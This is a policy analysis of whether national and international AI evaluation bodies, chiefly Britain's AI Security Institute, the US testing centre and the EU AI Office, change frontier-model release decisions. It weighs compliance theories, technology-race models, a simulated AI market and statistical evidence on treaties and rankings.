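# Do international AI evaluation bodies change deployment decisions?

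## What these bodies are and what would count as changing a decision

An AI evaluation body is a national or international institution that tests AI models for governments or assesses the evidence about them. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. By mid-2024 the United States, Japan, Canada and Singapore had similar bodies. These bodies work mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some do pre-release testing, in which a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic lets them examine a model before making it generally available. Their staff look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for ways round the model's safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use or behaviour, from training a model to refuse certain requests to restricting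 who may use it.

It is hard to establish whether this work changes what developers release and what governments allow. Even when a developer changes a release after an evaluation body finds a fault, the finding may not have caused the change. The developer may have found the same fault in its own tests or decided on the change months earlier.

At the start of December 2026, AISI published results showing that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the institute's most advanced cyberattack test in 5 hours 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI had planned to use that test for several months. OpenAI had released the model two weeks earlier. The company said that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had tighter safeguards against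 high-risk cyber requests. In the statement as TRT Haber reported it, OpenAI did not say that AISI's testing led to the tighter safeguards. The company might have shipped the same safeguards if AISI had never seen the model.

In a contrasting American case from the same year, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, and the models went offline. The department's own AI testing centre, then called CAISI (earlier the US AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 CAISSI), seems to have tested the technology only days before. But *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, attributed the outcome to a struggle among people with influence over the president and found little sign that the tests had mattered. The link between the tests and the controls therefore looks weak, despite their close timing.

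### Decisions, and how far they can change

A deployment decision is a developer's choice whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to release a model, or a state's choice to permit, restrict, export, buy or use one. For developers, changes come in four grades:

1. Safeguards altered. The model goes to the planned users on the planned date, with different filters, refusals or monitoring.
2. Timing altered. The developer holds the release back, or brings it forward.
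3. Audience narrowed. Only some of the planned users get the model, or only some get its full abilities.
4. Release refused or withdrawn.

The grades rank changes by how much of its plan the developer gives up. A higher grade doesn't necessarily mean more harm prevented, since a repaired filter may prevent more than a two-week delay. One release can include changes of several grades.

Evidence for the lowest grade is the easiest to find, because developers publish system cards, which report a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Transformer counted multiple vulnerabilities reported as found by AISI, and none by CAISI, in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable. Such an entry shows that the developer received the finding, but doesn't by itself show that the developer fixed the vulnerability or would have missed it otherwise.

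States have different choices. They can permit or restrict a model, as the European Union's AI Act allows in its market. They can control its export, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos and Fable. They can decide whether to buy it. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists a memorandum under which CAISI supports evaluation when federal agencies buy AI. States can also decide whether their own officials should use a model, and CAISI's assessments of foreign models bear directly on that choice.

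An evaluation body may have influenced a release that went ahead unchanged. A developer that expects a hard test may strengthen its safeguards beforehand, so the testers find no problems. A good result may also give a hesitant developer or ministry the confidence to go ahead, in which case the body changed the decision.

### Three tests for a claim of influence

A claim that a finding changed a decision has to pass three tests:

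1. The finding came before the decision.
2. The decider had the finding.
3. The decider would otherwise have acted differently.

The order of events is usually clear from their dates, though publication dates can mislead. AISI's results on GPT-6.2 Astra appeared after the release, but the institute had worked on a pre-release version, so OpenAI may have known the results well before the public did. A company or government may also decide something long before announcing it.

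To establish that a decider had the finding, we need to know who briefed whom. AISI gave the British Prime Minister its cyber results before he called publicly for limits on AI at the end of November 2026, so he had the finding. In Washington the route is less clear. CAISI's head at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the capabilities of Anthropic's model, but Transformer did not list him among the officials who weighed in on the first response. In October 2026 the White House was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to a Reuters item that CNA ran as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move might get findings to the people who decide. Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press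 report, feared that it might also lead to altered or muted findings, and receiving a softened finding would not really count as having it.

Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what the decision-maker would have done without the finding. The available evidence is indirect, such as a release plan written before the test, a similar model that nobody outside the company tested, or the decision-maker's own account. That account needs care because a developer loses little by crediting a government tester and gains credibility, since the credit makes its product look vetted.

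Voluntary testing adds a selection effect, which makes testing appear influential when the developers who join or comply would have acted the same way anyway. Suppose five of ten developers would repair any serious fault they learned of, and their own staff would find every such fault. These five sign up for government testing and repair their faults afterwards. The other five don't sign up and repair nothing. Comparing the two groups would make testing look fully effective, even though the first five would have made the same repairs without it.

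The counterfactual test can also understate an evaluator's influence. If AISI and a private laboratory report the same fault in the same week, and either report alone would have led the developer to act, then neither evaluator passes the test. Yet the developer might have done nothing if neither had reported the fault. When findings overlap, it is fairer to ask what would have happened if nobody outside the company had looked.

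Comparing institutions does not remove these difficulties, because there are few institutions and they differ in many ways. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI, including AISI, and warned that six cases can suggest patterns but cannot support causal inference. In that sample, the weakest institutions tended to oversee the most capable systems, so the effect of institutional weakness could not be separated from the effect of system capability. Comparing AISI with the European regulator poses a similar problem, because they differ in staff, location and dealings with developers as well as in legal powers.

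### The bodies as of December 2026

A body's demand is binding if the decider has a legal duty to comply or faces a penalty that it cannot avoid by declining to take part. By this definition, only one of the six bodies in the table has binding powers over a release.

| Body | Who belongs to it | Does it test models itself? | How it gets access | Must anyone obey it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
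| AI Security Institute (AISI) | A directorate of the UK's science and technology department | Yes, before and after release | Developers grant it voluntarily | No |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | A centre within NIST, in the US Commerce Department | Yes, before and after release | Voluntary agreements; anyone can download open-weight models | No |
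| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) | Government bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US | Only through its members | Through its members | No |
| AI Office | Staff of the European Commission | It has the power to | Legal right under the AI Act | Yes, providers of general-purpose models on the EU market |
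| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appoints in their personal capacity | No | None; it assesses existing research | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers whom governments nominate | No | None; it synthesises existing research | No |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most money and the longest record of the national testers, and in October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). But it has no power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, while noting that it depends on developers' goodwill. One of the aims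 on its homepage is to "affect how AI is developed".

CAISSI's mandate covers a narrower range of risks but includes more political duties. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons, assessments of rival countries' systems, and a duty to guard against foreign regulation of American technology. When the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, described the hoped-for result as "voluntary product improvements".

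Its position has since weakened. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. In November, ABC News reported that the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer, which included a federal loan, put the centre's funds at about $15 million and AISI's at almost six times as much.

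American policy keeps pre-release testing voluntary on paper. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify as covered, using a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objected that the same official helps to set the standard and then applies it.

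Practice is harder to classify. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would, in effect, formalise what the administration already does. This seems to conflict with section 3(c), but both can be true because the government has other powers. CIO Dive quoted a commentator who noted that it could still affect a release through the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry. The export controls on Mythos and Fable were also binding. In each case the power belongs to the president or a department, and no law requires them to consult CAISSI first. Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would change this by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department and giving the government power to block dangerous models.

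The AI Office is a different kind of body because it supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 analysis published on the OECD's AI policy site, singled it out for its legal guarantees of access and its ability to impose sanctions. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, fine its provider, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Those powers apply only in the European market. A developer that dislikes a demand can keep its model out of Europe, although that is itself a deployment decision.

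Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into information about what someone does, a forum where that person must justify it, and the power to impose consequences. AISI and CAISI get whatever information developers choose to give them and can discuss it with those developers, but neither body can impose consequences.

The Network joins national bodies of this sort and has no authority over them. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Its members run some joint tests, but its stated purpose is the science of measurement. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*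 records agreement on matters such as clear objectives and repeatable methods, but not on how flexible a reporting template should be. Members also have national aims. The American centre took part to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The table gives the ten members NIST listed in February 2026.

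The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report gather published research for governments, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate change. Neither examines a model on a developer's premises or decides whether it can be released. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025 to produce assessments that inform policy without prescribing it.

No global body can stop a release, but in December 2026 the British government was trying to start something closer to a body that could. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that Prime Minister Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Under the compact, independent experts would be able to check how developers manage risk. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to the companies, which remained free to decline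 it.

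## Theories and models of when a shared finding changes behaviour

Most evaluation bodies can only persuade. Political scientists have studied a similar problem in treaties and environmental science, where governments often receive rules or advice that nobody can force them to follow. Their explanations of who listens and why lead to different expectations about AI testing.

### Four accounts of influence

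States keep most of their treaty commitments most of the time, although few treaties carry serious penalties. *On Compliance* (Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, 1993) argues that this is normal, because governments sign treaties that suit them and following an agreed rule takes less effort than weighing every decision afresh. When a state breaks a rule, the usual reasons are that the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to comply, or the change takes years. Punishment does little about any of these, so the paper recommends managing compliance through reporting, clearer rules and technical help.

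On this view, an AI evaluation body has most influence when a developer wants to fix a flaw but hasn't found it or doesn't know how to fix it. The body should get results by sending engineers a fault they can reproduce and then testing the repair. A vague warning should achieve little, even if correct. Large developers have more engineers than any government tester, so the body has to offer something they lack, such as specialist knowledge of weapons.

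George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that high compliance may only show that treaties require little. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), they defined a treaty's depth as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty needs no enforcement because nobody gains much by breaking it. As treaties get deeper, the gain from cheating grows, so the penalty has to grow too.

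An evaluation body without penalties should therefore succeed in getting filters repaired but fail when it asks a company to hold back a profitable model for months. A developer's acceptance of nearly all of a tester's recommendations would be weak evidence of influence, because the tester may have asked only for what it expected to get. The main objection to relying on enforcement is that penalties also hurt whoever imposes them. A government that blocks its own leading developer may lose tax revenue, tools for its agencies and ground to foreign rivals, so the developer may doubt the threat. Depth is also hard to measure because it depends on what would have happened otherwise, so researchers have turned to statistical tests of selection effects.

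The argument so far assumes that governments know what they want. Peter Haas, in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), considered cases where they don't. A minister facing a technical problem may not know which policy would serve the country, and so turns to specialists. Haas called a network of specialists an epistemic community if its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. When members of one network advise several governments or take posts in them, those governments may come to want similar things.

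An AI evaluation body would then have its effect over years, largely through staff who brief ministers and move into government jobs, taking with them a shared idea of what makes a model dangerous. The British Prime Minister's call for limits on AI after AISI briefed him fits this pattern, though he may have had other reasons. But governments choose which experts to hear. A president who already opposes regulation can consult researchers who agree with him, and it will look to outsiders as though they persuaded him. AI researchers also disagree about the gravest risks, so there may be no single community for governments to listen to.

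*Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash et al., 2003) argues that scientific information is more likely to influence action when its users find it salient, credible and legitimate. Information is salient if it bears on a choice the user faces, credible if it meets the user's standards of evidence, and legitimate if the process that produced it treated the user's interests and values fairly.

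A report's timeliness and credibility can conflict. A tester that works closely with a developer learns when the release decision is due and can report in time, but outsiders may trust its results less. Users may also judge the same report differently. An American agency might accept CAISI's assessment of a Chinese model, while officials in Beijing could reject it as the work of a rival.

The main weakness of this account is that it can become circular. If a ministry ignores a report, an analyst can always conclude that the report lacked salience or legitimacy. Testing the claim would require researchers to measure users' views of the assessment before they decide. A developer may also find a report timely, sound and fair and still release the model because delay costs too much.

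### A worked decision

The costs in that last case can be written as a simple rule. Suppose a developer must choose between releasing a model now and delaying it to fix a possible flaw. It delays if

s × q × r × L + M > D

Here L is the harm a serious flaw would cause, and s is the share of that harm the developer would bear, for instance through lawsuits and lost customers. q is the chance that the model has such a flaw, and r is the share of the harm that a fix would remove. The product of these four terms is the loss the developer expects to avoid by fixing the model. M is the expected penalty for releasing against a finding, and D is the cost of delay.

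The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any real release. In every row L is 100 and r is 0.8.

| Situation | s | q | M | D | Left side | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No finding yet | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 5 | 4 | Release |
| A finding raises the chance of a flaw | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 5 | 24 | Delay |
| Same finding, but the developer bears a tenth of the harm | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0 | 5 | 2.4 | Release |
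| The same developer faces a penalty | 0.1 | 0.30 | 3 | 5 | 5.4 | Delay |
| No penalty, but a rule holds rivals back too | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 2.4 | Delay |

A developer that bears all the harm delays once it thinks the chance of a serious flaw is above 6.25%. If it bears only a tenth of the harm, the threshold rises to 62.5%, so the tester has to convince it that a serious flaw is more likely than not. The penalty of 3 lowers the threshold to 25%. A rule that also binds rivals lowers it to 12.5%, because it cuts the cost of delay to 1.

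The theories disagree partly about which of these quantities an evaluation body can change. The technical help Chayes and Chayes recommended would raise r by making the fix work better, or lower D by making it quicker. Downs and his colleagues would focus on changing M, which is also the aim of proposals for certification and fines. The experts Haas describes might persuade a government to count harms it had ignored and then to make developers bear more of them. Cash and his colleagues explain what determines whether the developer believes the report enough to revise q.

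Trust in the finding matters even when there is a penalty. Suppose the developer bearing a tenth of the harm only half believes the finding and revises q from 0.05 to 0.175 instead of 0.30. With the penalty of 3, the left side comes to 4.4 and the developer releases, although the same penalty would have prevented release at 0.30.

A finding can also make a developer less cautious. If a developer bears all the harm and initially puts the chance of a flaw at 10%, the left side is 8 and it delays. If a clean test lowers its estimate to 5%, the left side falls to 4 and it releases. If delay had cost only 1, the test would have made no difference, because the developer would have delayed at either estimate.

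Penalties create a further problem when testing is voluntary. In the fourth row of the table, the developer loses 5 by delaying and avoids an expected loss of 2.4, so it ends up 2.6 worse off than if it had been free to release. A developer that foresees this may refuse the test, so the penalty works only if it is binding.

### When information makes a race more dangerous

How much a developer loses by delaying depends on how close its rivals are, and test results can reveal that. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models how knowledge of a rival's progress affects safety when two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous military technology, and gives advanced AI as one example.

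Each state starts with a capability x, drawn at random from a known range, and chooses a level of safety z between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is x − z. The winner deploys the technology, which succeeds with probability z and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. A state gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins and succeeds, where η is enmity, or how much a state minds losing to this particular rival.

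Luck also plays a part. If one state's performance exceeds the other's by g, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−λg))

where λ is the decisiveness of the race (the paper writes s for safety and m for decisiveness). A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when λ is 1, 73% when it is 10 and over 99% when it is 50. In a decisive race, a little less safety can therefore buy a much better chance of victory.

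Emery-Xu and colleagues compared three situations: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or both know both. Disclosure moves the states from the second situation to the third, which can have opposite effects on safety. If the states learn that they are far apart, the laggard has little to gain from cutting corners and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. If they learn that they are close, both have a reason to sacrifice safety for a narrow win.

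The second effect is clearest in the limiting case where luck plays no part. With public information, the leader chooses a safety level equal to the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity and the gap are both 0.9, the leader chooses full safety. With the same enmity and a gap of 0.09, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

Secrecy is also dangerous, because a state that knows it is weak will suspect it is behind and take risks to catch up. In a race without luck, this matters only when both states are weak, since otherwise the stronger and more careful one wins. When luck plays a larger part, a reckless state that is behind wins more often. Public information is therefore safer than secrecy when decisiveness is low, meaning luck matters more, and can be more dangerous when decisiveness is high. In the paper's main numerical example,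 with enmity at 0.9, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two above a decisiveness of 6. States that don't know even their own capability are never in more danger than states that know only their own, because they can't tell whether taking risks would help them.

The paper illustrates the model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted without proof about missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. The authors suggest that credible information might have prevented this race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 did provide credible information, but it showed that the Soviet Union was a close rival, and President Eisenhower responded by giving the delayed American satellite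 project priority again. These cases show how the mechanism could work, but they don't test the model. The space race is also an awkward example of a dangerous race, since the authors concede that it probably carried less risk than many other technology races.

Applied to AI, the model gives a reason to treat news about capability differently from news about a flaw. When AISI published GPT-6.2 Astra's result on its hardest cyberattack test, other governments learned something about how far ahead OpenAI was. In this model, whether that calmed them or made them hurry would depend on how close they thought their own developers were and how much a small lead was worth. A report that a safeguard fails could persuade a developer to fix it without telling rivals much about what the AI system can do. But the two kinds of news are often hard to separate, because the best evidence that a safeguard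 matters may be a demonstration of what the system can do without it.

Several assumptions limit how well this model applies to AI. In it, safety always reduces performance, whereas some fixes to an AI system may also make it a better product. The states know how decisive the race is, and they can't leave it, choose what to reveal, spy on each other or make agreements. In the basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster, which doesn't suit AI well because the second-best developer also releases its models. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety matter as well, overall risk rose because each state got less of the benefit of its own care and so took less, like the developer above that bears only a tenth of the harm.

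Related models make the effect of a large gap less certain. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard holds back a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier model in which a larger gap lowers risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. Telling a bitter rival that it is far behind could therefore raise the risk. *The IAEA Solution* considers a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. An evaluation body could help by showing both sides how their capabilities compare, but the laggard would hold back because of what it received in exchange.

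### A simulated market with advisory audits

These models leave out customers, investors and the press, all of whom may react to a test before a regulator does. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that includes them. It has six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each run covers 40 monthly rounds. In each round, the developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, the evaluator publishes scores, and accidents happen at random, less often to developers that spend more on safety. Customers, the regulator and funders then respond.

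The researchers ran two versions of the simulation. In one, large language models played the developers, the regulator and the funders, while fixed rules governed the media and the customers. In the other, fixed rules governed all of them. Running both versions let the researchers check whether a result depended on how a language model reasoned.

Their main experiment compared public benchmarks, which are standard tests whose content developers can prepare for, with private ones. It measured the gap between a model's score and how well the model served the customers whose needs most resembled the test. When language models made the decisions, moving from public to private tests narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on 3. When fixed rules were used instead, the gap narrowed on 9.

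Secrecy made things worse on some benchmarks, including clinical reasoning. The public version mainly rewarded medical knowledge, while the hidden version gave more credit to general reasoning. Developers were stronger in general reasoning because they had invested in it to do well on the other tests, so scores rose although the models were no more useful to medical customers. This no longer happened when the researchers gave the hidden test the same content mix as the public one. They had written the hidden mixes by hand, so the result shows that a secret test can mislead its users, but not how often real ones do. If a government tester keeps its test secret, developers may be unable to train for it, but ministers may still get a score that isn't relevant to their decision.

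The simulation provides much less evidence on whether audits change behaviour. The regulator can ask for voluntary commitments, publish advisories, require disclosure, order an audit or impose a sanction. The researchers modelled the audit on AISI's pre-release testing and made it advisory, so it can't block a deployment. It reduces the developer's research efficiency by 15% for three rounds. In one run, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single round after a critical accident. The regulator ordered an audit five rounds later, which was a smaller penalty than the loss of customers.

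The researchers found that removing the regulator altogether had no stable effect on market concentration, while removing accidents consistently increased it. Without accidents, the same developer ended with 78% to 82% of the market, compared with 59% to 74% in matching runs. These results don't establish that regulators matter less than accidents, because the language models playing the developers were never told what the regulator had done. They could notice only its effects, such as slower research, so they couldn't respond to an audit's findings. In the version with fixed rules, a developer did move money into safety after the regulator singled it out, but only because the researchers had written that response into the rules.

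The simulated developers also never decide whether or when to release a model, and they have no internal tests that could stop a release. They therefore can't delay a release, restrict access or withdraw a model. Dave and colleagues say the simulation is a source of hypotheses and doesn't predict how any real market will behave.

In one version, the evaluator earned money from the developers it scored by selling them extra attempts and early access to information about new tests. In the two runs with language models, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction widened slightly, by about 0.01 on average. Two runs are too few to establish an effect, but a wider gap is what one would expect when developers can pay for several attempts and report the best. Customers or ministers who know about such payments would have good reason to trust the scores less.

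The experiment most relevant to evaluation bodies has only been outlined. A developer would promise a certain level of safety spending, and the regulator would check some months later and penalise a broken promise. The researchers could vary the chance of detection and the size of the penalty to see when developers keep their promises. They would also have to let the developers see what the auditor found.

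## Statistical studies and experiments on treaties, ratings and research advice

Treaties have a much longer record than AI testing, and many researchers have measured their effects. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed this research to test whether treaties achieve what their drafters wanted. They found 224 quantitative studies and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Hoffman wrote in a summary for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find the 224 studies.

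The studies cover six fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Poirier and Hoffman, two members of the team, report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers, that only trade and finance treaties made measurable progress towards their aims. Some treaties may have done harm. Child labour rose and human rights practices worsened among countries that had joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, possibly because repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences afterwards. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a trade treaty, was associated with lower rates of child labour.

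The team also compared treaties outside trade and finance by four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency, and enforcement through measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results. That fits Downs and his colleagues' argument that demanding agreements need penalties, and it is discouraging for bodies like AISI, which rely on oversight and transparency. These treaties are only loosely comparable to AISI, though, because a treaty's transparency clause may only require governments to report on themselves, while AISI can send a developer a fault that the developer's engineers can reproduce.

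Studies that measured a treaty's effect from signing found larger effects than studies that measured it from ratification or entry into force. This is hard to reconcile with the finding on enforcement, because penalties normally apply only once a treaty is in force and so can't easily explain an early effect. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves persuade governments. Another possibility is that governments sign when they have already begun to change.

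The synthesis is weakest on the size of effects. To combine outcomes as different as child labour and trade, the team converted every result to a z-statistic, which measures how far an estimate lies from zero relative to its margin of error. A small effect can have a high z-statistic if the sample is large. The pooled figures therefore measure how clearly treaties in a field had an effect, but give little indication of how large that effect was.

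### Ratings and lists

Rating is closer to AI testing, because a rating body examines particular countries and publishes a judgement on each. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It periodically reviews how well countries apply them, according to Lawfare, and publishes lists of those that fall short.

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) describes how FATF lists change policy through financial markets. When the FATF lists a country, banks and investors treat the listing as new information about risk and may restrict the country's access to capital. That restriction gives the government a reason to pass the laws the FATF wants. This works only if investors trust the FATF's assessments and the country is competing for their money.

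The middle step of that route is in dispute. In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, a conference paper they describe as work in progress, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) report results that count against the market explanation. The lists could still work in other ways, since ministers might fear a loss of capital that never comes, or might find the listing embarrassing.

Any comparison of listed and unlisted countries may also overstate the list's effect. The FATF lists countries because their controls are weak, so these countries have the most laws left to pass. They could pass more laws than other countries in the following years even if the list had no effect.

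AI evaluation bodies don't have banks to act on their findings, but large customers, insurers or cloud companies could play a similar part.

The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking provides more detailed evidence. The Bank scored countries on how quickly and cheaply firms could deal with regulations, such as those for starting a business. It published its first data online in 2002 and a full ranking from 2006. Coverage grew from 133 countries in the 2004 edition to 190, according to the World Bank's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*.

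Politicians paid attention to the ranking. In 2006 King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia said he wanted his country in the top ten by 2010, and Russia's president set a target of 20th place by 2018. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) made three comparisons to test whether the ranking also changed regulation.

Doshi and colleagues first looked at governments that had set up committees to use the Bank's indicators. More than 50 had done so by 2015. Between 2007 and 2014, these governments made 2.7 relevant reforms a year, compared with 1.2 for other governments. They rose 11 places in the ranking on average, while the others fell 13. They also gained about 1.03 places per reform, compared with 0.55 for the others, which suggests that they chose reforms with the score in mind. But a government that already wants to reform is more likely to set up a committee. The researchers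 didn't know when the committees began, so they couldn't check whether reform sped up afterwards.

Next they looked for a change in 2006, when the full ranking appeared, using data from 134 countries on the number of procedures, the days, the cost and the minimum capital needed to start a business. All four fell faster after 2006. After allowing for the existing downward trend, the researchers found a break only in cost, which was about 5% lower than expected, and procedures, which were about 2% lower. Both estimates fall slightly short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Lists of the best and worst performers had also appeared a year earlier, so the ranking was introduced gradually. The full ranking then covered every country at once, leaving no unranked group for comparison.

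The third comparison was a randomised experiment with 150 American investment professionals. All read four facts about the economy of an unnamed country. The researchers told some that it ranked 30th for ease of doing business, told others that it ranked 130th, and gave the rest no rank. Those told it ranked 30th scored 1.13 points higher than those told it ranked 130th on a seven-point scale of willingness to recommend investing.

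Almost all of that difference came from the bad rank. Compared with no rank, a rank of 130 lowered willingness by 0.98 points, while a rank of 30 raised it by only 0.15, which could easily be chance. If customers for AI models react the same way, a bad government test result would hurt a developer much more than a good one would help. A developer with doubts about its model would do better to stay out of voluntary testing, unless customers took the lack of a result as a bad sign. The experiment didn't test this, because the investors who saw no rank had no reason to think the country was hiding one. It also measured only what people said about a hypothetical country, not real investments.

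A better rank didn't always mean that business had become easier. Doshi and colleagues cite research that compared the Bank's scores, which were based on formal rules, with surveys of firms. Some firms in countries that ranked low for construction permits got them faster than firms in countries that ranked higher. A government could therefore gain places by changing the rules on paper.

The Bank's own staff could also change the scores. In January 2018 its chief economist, Paul Romer, told the Wall Street Journal that the Bank had manipulated the ranking to hurt Chile's socialist government, then withdrew the claim. Sandefur and Wadhwa wrote in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings* that the accusation was probably wrong but that the numbers weren't credible either. The Bank suspended the report in 2020 because of irregularities in the data. It ended the report in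 September 2021, after a law firm it had hired concluded that staff, under pressure from senior managers, had altered figures to improve China's position.

The irregularities were in the 2018 and 2020 editions, so they don't directly undermine reform counts that end in 2014. But they show that people have an incentive to corrupt a score once governments care about it. An AI evaluation body whose results affected sales or export controls could face similar pressure from developers and its own government.

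### Does signing an agreement change behaviour?

The governments with reform committees may already have wanted reform. This selection effect is hard to remove even with three decades of data, as a dispute about one article of the International Monetary Fund's treaty shows.

IMF members that accept Article VIII promise, among other things, not to restrict payments to foreigners for trade and other current transactions. The IMF doesn't directly reward members for accepting it or punish them for refusing, and a member can't formally withdraw the promise. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than other members to impose restrictions, after allowing for measured differences between them. She attributed this to governments putting their reputations at stake when they sign.

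von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, went back to Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations and other members in 76%, a gap of 50 points. The question was how much of this gap was there before anyone signed.

Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the last four years before signing. After von Stein adjusted for measured economic differences, these countries' behaviour in those years was indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. This was to be expected, because the IMF usually encouraged members to remove restrictions before urging them to sign.

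Controlling for measured differences can't fully solve the problem, because a government's commitment to open markets may lead it both to sign and to avoid restrictions, and nobody can measure that commitment directly. Von Stein therefore modelled the two choices together. In simplified form:

tendency to sign = measured factors + μ

tendency to restrict = measured factors + ε

Here μ and ε stand for the unmeasured influences on signing and on restrictions, respectively. If governments with a high μ tend to have a low ε, those that sign for unmeasured reasons also tend to be those that would have avoided restrictions anyway. A researcher who simply compares signatories with non-signatories would then mistake the effect of their attitudes for an effect of the treaty. Von Stein used separate equations for restrictions by signatories and by non-signatories, and estimated the correlation between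 μ and ε in each group. It was −0.53 for signatories and −0.34 for non-signatories, but the latter was not statistically significant.

She then calculated how likely the average non-signatory was to impose restrictions, and how likely it would have been had it signed. Signing lowered the probability by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, and by almost nothing from the second year on. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens for countries that already behave as it requires, and does little to constrain them after they sign.

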